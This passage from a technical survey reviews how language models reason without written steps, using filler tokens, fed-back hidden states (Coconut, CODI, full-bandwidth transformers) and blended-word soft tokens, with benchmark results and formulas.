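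The most direct evidence comes from measurements inside DeepSeek V3. Without filler, the answer position gives the question up to 16 per cent of its attention at layer 40. With filler dots, this falls to 3 or 4 per cent, while the dots receive 13 to 18 per cent and attend to the question. To test whether the answer depends on what the dots hold, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. They copied only the cached keys and values at the dots from one question into the other. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the second question's candidate answers, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. This suggests that the dots hold the results of computation specific to the question and that the model uses them, though it evidently has other routes to the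 answer too.

This doesn't account for every gain. With no solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B improved from 57 to 61 per cent on multiplication when it counted before answering. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the counting tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question, and accuracy stayed at 61 per cent. Those tokens could not have been used for computation on the problem, but they may have helped by shifting positions or spreading attention differently.

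Small models needed a lot of help to acquire this ability, and nobody has shown how large models acquired it. Training to write long chains of thought isn't necessary, since DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have the ability without that training. Training for the ability directly has not been easy. When Baherwani and colleagues applied reinforcement learning (training by reward) to Qwen3-235B, the model developed strong preferences among fillers but gained no lasting benefit from them.

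### Which problems should benefit

Filler should help most when a problem has several parts that a model can work on separately. Greenblatt found that models are better at adding up several unrelated facts than at following a chain of the same number of facts, and that filler helps substantially with the adding. A model can also do a side task in parallel. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" if the product was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products the model caught from 34 to 45 per cent without hurting its multiplication. A product is odd exactly when both numbers end in an odd digit, so the model can check this without finishing the multiplication. Filler did not significantly help with two harder conditions, which involved remainders after division by 3 and by 7.

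The gains on chained facts and systems of equations are more surprising, since those problems are sequential and dots add no depth. Dots probably helped because the chains were short enough to fit within the model's layers, but a single position often failed to complete them. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values in DeepSeek V3 appear in the same order of layers with or without dots, but are spread over more positions with dots. The model therefore seems to be doing its ordinary single pass with more room, rather than something like a written derivation. Greenblatt's first tests had left open whether filler helps with more than arithmetic, and the letter questions from Brauer and colleagues show that it does.

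Filler tokens should help little with long chains of reasoning. In Greenblatt's tests, every model was at or near chance on four chained facts, even with filler. Depth may not be the only obstacle there. Recalling each fact from memory also seems to be a large part of the difficulty, because Opus 4.5 got over 75 per cent of four-step chains right when the prompt repeated the problem along with tables of all the facts needed. But a model tracking cups through hundreds of swaps, for example, would eventually run out of layers however many filler dots followed the question.

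Filler also helps only when the problems are neither too hard nor already easy for the model. Qwen3.5-397B solved about 1 per cent of the arithmetic problems and no filler changed that, while GPT-5.5 solved 99.8 per cent without any. Even when filler helps, it helps less than written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent of the competition problems without filler, 51 per cent with counting as filler, and 91 per cent with a written chain of up to 12,000 tokens.

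## How does a model reason by feeding its hidden states back in?

A model can feed a hidden state back in as its next input. This carries results to the first layer, which filler tokens don't do, so each step can build on the one before with no written words in between. The best-known method, Coconut, did better than written reasoning on a logic puzzle that requires search but much worse on maths. A later method, CODI, closed much of that gap by training the model differently. The full-bandwidth transformer of 2026 feeds hidden states back all the time, alongside the ordinary words.

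### How Coconut runs

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In language mode, the model generates tokens as usual. A special marker after the question switches it to latent mode, where it uses its last hidden state as the next input instead of choosing a token. A second marker switches it back to language mode for the answer.

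If the opening marker $x_i$ is at position $i$, the hidden state at a later latent position $t$ is

$$h_t = \text{Transformer}\big(e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i),\; h_i, \ldots, h_{t-1}\big)$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$ and $h$ is the hidden state after the last layer. An ordinary model would have token embeddings in place of $h_i$ to $h_{t-1}$. The swap is possible because a hidden state has as many entries as an embedding, and the model's final normalisation keeps those entries from being too large.

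A pretrained model has never received its own hidden states as input, and nobody can supply the correct vectors for it to imitate. Coconut therefore starts by training the model on written solutions, then gradually removes the written steps.

### Replacing the written steps

Hao and colleagues built a test called ProsQA, whose problems consist of statements about invented categories. One problem gives 23 statements and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The solution has three steps:

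1. Tom is a terpus.
2. Every terpus is a brimpus.
3. Every brimpus is a lempus.

There are also false trails. Every terpus is a fompus and every fompus is a yerpus, but nothing follows from being a yerpus.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to write out all three steps. Each later stage replaces the earliest remaining step with a continuous thought.

| Stage | Continuous thoughts | Text the model must still produce |
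|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | steps 1, 2 and 3, then the answer |
| 1 | 1 | steps 2 and 3, then the answer |
| 2 | 2 | step 3, then the answer |
| 3 | 3 | the answer |

At stage 3, this problem takes four forward passes. The first processes the question and the opening marker, and the hidden state at the marker becomes the first thought. The second takes that thought as input and produces the second thought, which the third uses to produce the third thought. The last processes the third thought and the closing marker, and the model predicts that Tom is a lempus. These passes have to run one after another, which makes training slow.

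The training loss is the usual one for predicting the next token, but it covers only the remaining text, not the question or the thoughts. Since the thoughts are numbers, the training signal from the text that follows can flow back through them. The first thought only has to help with what comes later, so it need not encode "Tom is a terpus". It could equally well represent both categories the problem gives for Tom, terpus and dumpus.

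The full schedule for ProsQA has six stages after the first, because the longest problems take six steps. At inference, Hao and colleagues fixed the number of thoughts at six, so the model uses six even on Tom's three-step problem. They also tried using a small classifier to determine when to stop, but it worked only about as well, so they kept the simpler method.

For maths, two thoughts replace each written step. For example, one problem asks for the yearly cost of cutting a lawn and takes four short calculations to solve. Three stages replace the first three calculations with six thoughts, and a final stage removes the fourth calculation without adding more thoughts.

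### Better on logic, worse on maths

Hao and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For GSM8k, the grade-school maths test, they trained it on about 386,000 synthetic problems. In ProntoQA, an existing logic test, the model must judge whether a statement about invented categories is true. They used 9,000 training problems for ProntoQA and about 18,000 for ProsQA, whose problems contain more distracting branches. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets, counting each continuous thought as one token.

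| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| No CoT | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Same stages, pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1 (2.2) | 100.0 (3.0) | 96.6 (8.2) |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 (2.3) | 99.9 (3.0) | 95.5 (8.2) |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 (8.2) | 52.4 (9.0) | 76.1 (14.2) |

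On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written reasoning and used less than a third of the tokens. On GSM8k, it scored twice as high as a model that answered immediately, but nearly 9 points lower than written reasoning. It was about three times as fast as written reasoning on both, taking 0.09 seconds per maths problem compared with 0.26.

The ProsQA result is weaker evidence for continuous thoughts than it first appears, because the same staged training scored 96.6 per cent with pause tokens in place of the thoughts and 95.5 per cent with nothing in their place. Most of the gain therefore came from gradually removing the written steps, and Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on the logic tests. On GSM8k, continuous thoughts scored 10 points more than pause tokens. GSM8k is therefore better evidence that feeding hidden states back helps,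 although Coconut scored lower on it than written reasoning did.

The written chains on ProsQA often went wrong early. In one problem, the model trained to write its steps reached a dead end and then invented a link to continue. Hao and colleagues gave the same problem to a Coconut model and ended latent mode early, so it had to write out the remaining steps. It ended at an irrelevant category after one latent thought but found the right path after two. Across the test set, accuracy rose with the number of thoughts, and invented links became rarer. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a search that keeps several branches open at once, based partly on probing the thoughts.

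Coconut helped larger models less. Llama 3.2-3B scored 26.0 per cent on GSM8k when answering at once and 31.7 per cent when using Coconut with one thought per step. For Llama 3-8B, accuracy rose only from 42.2 to 43.6 per cent. Hao and colleagues suggest that switching to reasoning in vectors is harder for larger models because they have had so much pretraining on language.

### CODI matches the state just before the answer

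Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, attribute Coconut's weakness on maths to its training in stages. If the model forgets something or learns it incompletely at one stage, the error carries over into the next. CODI drops the stages and trains one model on two tasks together. The teacher task is to write out the steps and then the answer. In the student task, the model gets only the question, produces six continuous thoughts, and then answers. A small extra network transforms each thought before it goes back into the model.

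CODI connects the two tasks at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", by training the student's hidden states there to match the teacher's. The model predicts the first token of the answer at this position, so the hidden states there must reflect whatever the written steps contribute to that token. Shen and colleagues justify this matching with a simplified model of attention, in which the written steps just add a term to the hidden state at the colon. The student's thoughts can then learn to add the same term.

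The total loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_T + \beta L_S + \gamma L_{\text{match}}$$

The first two are the usual losses for predicting text, on the steps and answer for the teacher ($L_T$) and on the answer alone for the student ($L_S$). The third measures how far apart the two sets of hidden states are at the colon, averaged over the model's $M$ layers:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\left|\,\text{sg}[h^{l}_{T}] - h^{l}_{S}\right|$$

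Here sg (stop gradient) means that this term adjusts only the student's side, so it doesn't pull the teacher's states towards the student's. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1, and $\gamma$ is 1 for GPT-2 and 20 for the larger Llama model.

CODI removes the last calculation from the teacher's text. If the written solution is 10 ÷ 5 = 2, then 2 × 2 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24, the teacher's text stops at 2 × 2 = 4. Otherwise the teacher could copy "24" from the last step, and its hidden state at the colon would contain little of the reasoning. Leaving the last step in cut GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k from 43.7 to 31.7 per cent. Without the matching term, the model learned written and latent reasoning as separate skills. It could still write out its reasoning well, but its accuracy with latent reasoning fell to 24.5 per cent.

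Shen and colleagues trained on two versions of the maths data, one with bare equations and one with full sentences. These are the GSM8k scores in per cent.

| Model | Training solutions | Written CoT | No CoT | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | equations | 44.1 | 19.1 | 43.7 |
| GPT-2 | sentences | 34.8 | 19.1 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | equations | 61.6 | 30.9 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | sentences | 54.1 | 30.9 | 49.7 |

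With GPT-2, CODI matched written reasoning and beat Coconut's published score by almost 10 points. With the larger Llama model, it trailed written reasoning by 6 points when the steps were equations and by 4 when they were sentences. CODI saves more time when the written steps are wordier. Llama took 0.27 seconds per problem with CODI, 0.73 with written equations and 1.62 with written sentences. Six latent thoughts also worked best for GPT-2 on this data, and adding more lowered accuracy.

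*SIM-CoT* (2025), a method that supervises individual reasoning steps, beat CODI on GSM8k by 1.5 points with Llama 3.2 3B and by 3.0 points with Llama 3.1 8B. On SVAMP, a simpler arithmetic test, the reported margins imply that CODI scored 78.1 per cent with the 8B model, compared with 73.1 for written reasoning. With a 1B model, Shen and colleagues had found written reasoning ahead on SVAMP, 66.7 to 61.1. So CODI doesn't consistently fall further behind written reasoning as models grow, though all these tests use short sums.

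Both methods fix the number of thoughts in advance and learn from written solutions. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) goes beyond both limits. Its model generates the opening and closing markers itself, so it chooses when to reason in vectors, and it is trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Other recent work on reinforcement learning had switched from feeding back hidden states to feeding back blends of word embeddings, because a model can sample different blends and learn from the ones that work.

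### Keeping the word as well as the vector

Coconut and CODI drop the token during latent steps, so the model produces no text there and the training data supplies no target for it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the token and combine it with the hidden state. The input at position $t$ becomes

$$u_t = \left(W^H h_{t-1}\right) \odot \sigma\!\left(W^G e_t\right)$$

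where $e_t$ is the embedding of the token just chosen, $h_{t-1}$ is the last hidden state from the previous pass, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. The function $\sigma$ turns each entry on the token's side into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two sides entry by entry. The token thus sets how much of each part of the transformed hidden state gets through.

In the sum-and-product example, sampling picked "4" over "3". A full-bandwidth transformer starts the next pass with both the embedding for "4" and the hidden state that produced the two probabilities, so its first layer can still use the information about "3".

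The model still writes ordinary text and runs its layers once per token. Feedback adds two matrix multiplications, less than 1 per cent of the computation in a pass. It lets much more information travel from one token to the next, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge makes the written reasoning harder to monitor. They stress that feedback does not lengthen the longest possible chain of computation, which already ran from token to token through the text.

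During training, an ordinary transformer processes all positions of a text at once. With feedback, it would have to process them in order, because each position needs the hidden state from the one before. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues run the whole text through the model several times. The first pass is ordinary. In the second, each position also receives the hidden state that the first pass computed for the position before it. The third pass uses the states from the second, and so on, so each extra pass carries the feedback one token further. They compute a loss on every pass.

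These passes take a lot of compute, so the longer training runs used single passes for the first 75 per cent of training. In one schedule, 22 per cent of all batches then had two passes and 3 per cent had three, which brought total compute to 1.28 times that of ordinary training. Without the three-pass batches, the feedback became unstable when it ran for longer than in training.

The models had 1 billion parameters and trained on up to 400 billion tokens, far more than Coconut or CODI used. After instruction tuning (training to follow requests), Wang and colleagues compared them with ordinary models of the same size. The table shows the full-bandwidth model that used 1.5 times as much compute as the ordinary model. In the two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts works.

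| Test | Ordinary, 400B tokens | Ordinary, 1T tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt processed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 68.4 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 |

Switching the feedback off in the same model lowered all four scores, so the gains didn't come only from the extra training. The gains were modest, about 1 to 4 points when the model processed the prompt once. Before instruction tuning, feedback gave no consistent gain on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems.

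The base models also tended to write shorter solutions when their hidden states were fed back in, which is expected if the hidden state holds some of the intermediate work. This effect weakened after instruction tuning or when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that those examples, taken from ordinary step-by-step writing, taught the model to write out every step again.

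### What the extra training buys

Training the 1.5-times model took as much compute as training an ordinary model on 600 billion tokens, but the comparison didn't include an ordinary model trained on that many tokens. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model at equal compute. They used smaller models, with 60 to 778 million parameters, and a simpler version of the method that adds the hidden state to the embedding. They used the spare compute to train the ordinary models for more passes over the same data.

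The result depended on the amount of distinct text per parameter. With a budget of two ordinary passes over the data, feedback needed 8 per cent more compute at 12.5 distinct tokens per parameter, but 44 to 48 per cent less at 400. These savings hold only for a model of fixed size. Feedback raised training compute by 20 to 27 per cent and helped about as much as 10 to 19 per cent more parameters would, so a larger ordinary model was the better use of the same compute. However, the larger model would use more compute for every token it generates, while feedback adds almost none during generation.

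Another group, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), retested the method in *Attention Latent Feedback* and found smaller benefits. They trained full-bandwidth versions of three models with 1.6 to 4.0 billion parameters, of which 61 to 162 million are active for any one token. At the smallest size, feedback helped as much as 18 per cent more training data would have, but running a second pass during the last quarter of training added about 25 per cent to the compute. At the largest size, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose from 37.5 to 38.5 per cent when the model processed the prompt twice, but it hardly rose when the model processed the prompt once.

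That last result is partly due to a change in training. Wang and colleagues sometimes turned off feedback for the start of a text, to prepare the model for prompts processed in a single pass without feedback. Xiong and colleagues dropped this step because it made the model worse at predicting text overall.

They also found that the hidden state works better when taken from a block below the last one. In their eight-block model, block 7 worked better than block 8, and in the ten-block model, block 8 worked best. The last block's state is specialised for predicting the next token, which the next position receives anyway. In their own variant, each part of every layer can use the previous token's results from the same depth and above. This raised the 13-task average to 39.7 per cent when the prompt was processed twice and 38.0 per cent when it was processed once.

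ByteDance Seed's *Recycler* (2026) also feeds back the token together with the hidden state. The team trained it through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reports that it outperforms models with two to three times as many parameters. This holds even when the team adds the feedback late in training, though adding it earlier helps more, according to the same report.

*The Temporal Residual* (2026) adds feedback to an already pretrained model with a few billion tokens of further training. It keeps the carried state in a separate stream instead of mixing it into the token's embedding. An experiment with filler tokens shows how much the carried state matters, because it lets each filler token add another sequential step.

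## Can a model feed itself a blend of words instead of a single word?

A model can take a weighted average of several words' embeddings as its next input, and some large models can do this without extra training. Early reports found small gains in accuracy and sometimes shorter reasoning. Later tests showed that models mostly follow the most probable word in the blend and soon lose the others. Training with blends has brought clearer benefits, mainly shorter outputs and more varied attempts. There is little evidence that models use blends to explore several lines of reasoning at once.

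### Averaging the candidates

To form a soft token, the model multiplies each token's embedding $e_k$ by the probability $p_k$ it gives that token, and adds up the results:

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_{k} p_k\, e_k$$

In the sum-and-product problem, suppose the model has rejected 5 and 5 and is choosing among three digits. Suppose also that embeddings have only two entries.

| Token | Probability | Embedding | Contribution |
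|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.6 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0) |
| "3" | 0.3 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.6) |
| "2" | 0.1 | (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Soft token | | | (1.1, 0.5) |

If an ordinary model sampled "4", its next input would be (2, 0). The soft token lies inside the triangle formed by the three embeddings, nearest to "4". When a model is almost certain of the next word, the soft token is almost identical to that word's embedding, which the model received as input during training.

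A raw hidden state may be very different from an embedding. In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) note that models with more than about 7 billion parameters usually use one matrix to embed input tokens and another to predict output tokens, so their hidden states and embeddings occupy different spaces. They tested several kinds of input on the reasoning model QwQ-32B without training it further. When fed raw hidden states, it solved no problems from the maths competition AIME 2024 or the coding test LiveCodeBench, and always ran to the limit of 32,768 steps. With soft tokens, it solved 73 per cent of the AIME problems and 57 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems.

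However, a blend can lie among the embeddings and still work poorly. A plain average of the five most probable tokens does, and it solved only about 7 per cent of each test. Weighting the tokens by probability probably helps by keeping most blends close to a single token. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that it averaged 0.18 for QwQ-32B's blends. That is roughly the entropy of a choice between two words with probabilities of about 95 and 5 per cent.

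### Soft Thinking and its stopping rule

In Soft Thinking, the model reasons in soft tokens until the marker that ends its reasoning becomes the most probable token, then writes the answer in ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues blend only the 5 to 30 most probable tokens.

Models have never trained on blends, and after many steps they can start repeating themselves until they reach the length limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a rule called Cold Stop, which computes the entropy at each step:

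$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If the entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps, the rule inserts the end marker. The tested thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.2, and the number of steps from 128 to 1,024. The three-digit example has an entropy of about 0.9, so it would reset the count.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on four maths and science tests and three coding tests. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and the change in length for problems answered correctly.

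| Model | Maths and science, written → soft | Change in length | Coding, written → soft | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.8 → 86.3 | −11.6% | 85.7 → 86.2 | −16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.3 → 83.0 | −22.4% | 83.2 → 84.1 | −19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.3 → 82.4 | −17.9% | 83.1 → 83.8 | −16.3% |

These gains are small, and the comparison gave Soft Thinking an advantage. Zhang and colleagues reported its results with the best of the thresholds and step counts they tried, while written reasoning had fixed settings and no stopping rule. QwQ-32B's largest gain was 6.5 points on AIME 2024, or about two of the test's 30 problems. Without Cold Stop, QwQ-32B did worse with soft tokens than with written reasoning on both tests where they tried this. It scored 73 per cent against 77 on AIME, and 57 against 62 on LiveCodeBench.

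### Keeping the sampled word in the blend

Mixture of Inputs, from Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, also needs no training. The model samples and writes a token as usual, but its next input combines that token with the probabilities it was sampled from. The weight of token $k$ in the blend is

$$w_k = \frac{H p_k + (\beta + 1 - H)\, y_k}{\beta + 1}$$

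where $y_k$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. Here $H$ is the entropy divided by its largest possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1, and a higher $\beta$ gives the sampled token more weight.

In the example above, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, $H$ is only about 0.08. If sampling picks "3" and $\beta = 1$, the next input is 97 per cent "3" and 2 per cent "4". Mixture of Inputs therefore changes the ordinary embedding only slightly, even at a fairly uncertain step.

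Zhuang and colleagues tested four models on AIME, LiveCodeBench, graduate-level science questions and a number puzzle called Countdown. They also tried a pure soft token, which leaves out the sampled word. The table shows average accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | Ordinary token | Pure soft token | Mixture of Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.9 | 61.0 | 74.2 |
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 53.1 | 47.0 | 55.5 |
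| Gemma-3-27B | 40.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 58.3 | 47.9 | 60.3 |

Mixture of Inputs scored an average of 1.8 points higher than ordinary generation. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because Zhuang and colleagues picked the best of 72 settings for Mixture of Inputs on AIME and Countdown, but the best of 12 for ordinary generation. On the other two tests, where the settings were fixed, the gain averaged 1.3 points. The method isn't designed to save tokens, and it slowed generation by about 4 per cent.

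### Do models follow only one word?

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* that Soft Thinking fails in its aim of letting a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. They ran Zhang and colleagues' code on eight tests and compared it with written reasoning, both with sampling and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. They also tried adding randomness to the blends. These are the average scores in per cent.

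| Model | Written, greedy | Written, sampled | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with added randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Plain Soft Thinking scored 2 to 6 points below sampled writing on every model. Wu and colleagues describe the method without Cold Stop, which may partly explain why they disagree with Zhang and colleagues.

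Wu and colleagues examined nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B to find out what happens to the blend. At each step, they compared the model's prediction after the soft token with its predictions after each of the two most probable tokens alone. The prediction after the soft token was nearly always almost identical to the one after the most probable token, and often had almost nothing in common with the one after the second most probable token.

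They then built blends of 60 per cent one word and 40 per cent another, choosing words that led to different continuations. They read the intermediate hidden states with the logit lens, which passes each state through the model's output layer as if it were the last. Both continuations appeared in the first two or three layers, but the 60 per cent word's continuation dominated in later layers. This creates a feedback loop, because the top word largely determines the next blend. The top words from a run of Soft Thinking resembled the text from greedy decoding much more than sampled text did.

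Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the same pattern on QwQ-32B. When they replaced a soft token with its most probable word, the hidden states barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the vectors point the same way). By itself, this is weak evidence against blends, since most of the blends already consisted almost entirely of one word.

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing the proportions. One blend was half a word for something red, such as "blood", and a quarter each of words for something green and something blue. When asked for the colour, the models gave "red" an average probability of 99.5 per cent. This collapse towards the largest share was generally worse in larger models. Backour scored two-word blends on a scale where 1 means that the final hidden state keeps the proportions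 exactly and 0 means that only the word with the larger share remains. Qwen3.5 scored 0.63 at 0.8 billion parameters and 0.13 at 27 billion. Untrained copies of the same networks scored 0.82 and 0.61, so training causes much of the collapse.

Even if the layers kept the proportions perfectly, feeding the blend back repeatedly would distort them. For two words A and B, let $u$ be A's share minus B's. In the simplest case, where neither side has an overall advantage, Backour shows that

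$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{L\,u_t}{2}\right)$$

where $L$ measures how differently the model continues after A and after B. With $L = 4$, a 60–40 blend becomes 69–31, then 82–18, 93–7 and 97–3. If $L$ stays below 2, the blend drifts towards 50–50 instead, and the model loses track of which word was ahead. In Backour's measurements on Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, $L$ was mostly above 2.

### Adding randomness

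Wu and colleagues' remedy is to add random noise to the logarithm of each probability before forming the blend, a method called Gumbel-Softmax:

$$y_k = \frac{\exp\left((g_k + \log p_k)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((g_j + \log p_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Here $g_k$ is the noise and $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose the noise is 0.1 for "4", 1.2 for "3" and 0.3 for "2". With $\tau = 0.5$, the setting Wu and colleagues used, the blend is 68 per cent "3", 30 per cent "4" and 1 per cent "2". Each word has the same chance of getting the largest weight as it has of being picked in ordinary sampling.

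This raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points over plain Soft Thinking, but by only 0.4 to 1.1 points over sampled writing. Most of the improvement therefore came from restoring the randomness that Soft Thinking had removed, and the blend itself added little.

### Training with noisy blends

Training might prevent the collapse. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, trained models on maths problems by reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts. A plain soft token is the same on every attempt, so they added random noise to each one. They also trained "fuzzy" versions, which use the same noise but almost no blending.

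At test time, all the models generally did best when they reasoned in ordinary words. The table shows their MATH-500 results in that setting. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved in one greedy attempt, then the percentage solved at least once in 32 sampled attempts.

| Model and training problems | Before training | Ordinary tokens | Fuzzy tokens | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
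| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 38.0 / 82.0 | 34.6 / 72.4 | 42.6 / 83.2 | 43.5 / 84.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 48.5 / 81.5 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 44.4 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 45.4 | 44.6 / 83.1 | 44.7 / 83.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, MATH | 29.0 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 83.6 | 58.1 / 84.4 | 54.7 / 84.4 |

No method was consistently best on a single attempt. Over 32 attempts, the Llama models scored higher after noisy training than after ordinary training. Ordinary training had made their attempts less varied and lowered their 32-attempt scores below where they started. For Qwen, the difference was under one point. Fuzzy tokens did about as well as soft ones, so the benefit seems to come more from the noise than from the blending. A higher score over 32 attempts shows variety between separate attempts, which doesn't mean the model explores several paths within one attempt.

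*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds randomness by sampling several tokens at each step and merging their embeddings. After reinforcement learning, its models beat ones trained on ordinary tokens at every number of attempts from 1 to 1,024, with shorter reasoning. It is unclear from those scores alone whether the models pursued the merged options in parallel. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) uses blends only to improve fine-tuning on written reasoning, by mixing each correct token's embedding with the model's own prediction.

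### MUX packs a written step into one vector

*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) uses a blend as a training target. The model feeds back its hidden states, as in Coconut, but each one must also predict a weighted mix of all the tokens in one written step. Each token's weight is a tenth smaller than the one before, so the mix preserves the order of the tokens. For the step "5 × 5 = 25", the five tokens get weights of 0.244, 0.220, 0.198, 0.178 and 0.160. The total for "5" is 0.442, and only the first and third weights add up to that. With equal weights, the mix would show that "5" appears twice but not where.

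With six latent steps, MUX scored 48.1 per cent on GSM8K with GPT-2, compared with 44.1 for written reasoning and 43.7 for CODI. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 68.1, above CODI's 61.1 but below written reasoning's 71.7. Written equations used 2.4 times as many reasoning tokens as MUX, and full sentences used 5.9 times as many. These results show compression, since each vector holds successive parts of one solution rather than competing solutions.

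Two search puzzles offer better evidence of parallel exploration. In one, the model must find the smallest non-negative total it can make by putting a plus or minus sign before each whole number in a list. For 5, 3 and 1, the answer is 5 − 3 − 1 = 1. In the other, it must decide whether five cards, combined from left to right, can make 24. The model gets one latent step per level of the search, too few to try the options one by one.

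MUX scored 99.6 per cent on the first puzzle and 88.7 on the second, compared with 84.6 and 84.3 for written reasoning. Suleymanzade and colleagues conclude that MUX tracks many partial results at once. That is plausible, but models that answered immediately already scored 68.4 and 74.4, so part of MUX's score doesn't depend on latent steps. The puzzles are also small, and the models were trained specifically for them.

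### Geometric latent reasoning takes shortcuts

Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, treat a written chain of reasoning as a path from one embedding to the next. They train a small extra layer to predict each move. If the chain goes from "4", with embedding (2, 0), to "3", with embedding (0, 2), the layer learns to predict the move (−2, 2). At test time the model makes a fixed number of moves without choosing words, then continues in text.

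When Qwen3-1.7B began with 10 or 20 latent moves on MATH-500, the median length of a correct solution fell from about 2,000 steps to about 350. With 10 moves, the median time across all problems, including those it got wrong, fell from 45.7 to 8.6 seconds. With a limit of 512 steps, the model using latent moves solved over 40 per cent of the problems, while written reasoning solved almost none because it usually reached the limit before finishing. With a limit of 4,096 steps, written reasoning did as well and often better.

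The latent moves themselves shorten the solutions. On GSM8K, the same trained model's median correct solution took about 1,000 steps with no latent moves, but fewer than 200 with five or ten. Kumar and colleagues also compared the latent states with written solutions and found that the states matched late stages of the reasoning, as if the model had skipped ahead. This is evidence that the model takes a shorter route, but it doesn't show that the model explores several routes at once.

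The vectors drifted away from familiar words, although the method was designed around the embedding space. By the last latent move, they were almost at right angles to the embeddings of the corresponding written tokens. Very long runs of latent moves lowered accuracy, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to small errors that build up when no word returns the model to a known input.

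## Can a written reasoning trace be compressed into fewer or abstract tokens?

A model can learn to do without most of its written steps, but how much accuracy it keeps depends on the task and on what replaces them. If nothing does, a small model can still multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly, but it loses a lot of accuracy on word problems. Replacing the steps with short sequences of vectors preserves more accuracy on word problems, though usually not all of it. A vocabulary of 64 invented symbols shortens the reasoning most. Models that reason in these symbols came within two points of written reasoning on competition maths while generating less than a tenth as many tokens.

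If nothing replaces the written steps, the model has to work out the start of its answer in a single forward pass. Replacing them with vectors or symbols lets the model still work in sequence, because both carry results back to the first layers. However, a symbol from a vocabulary of 64 carries at most 6 bits, far less than a vector can hold.

### Deleting the steps a few at a time

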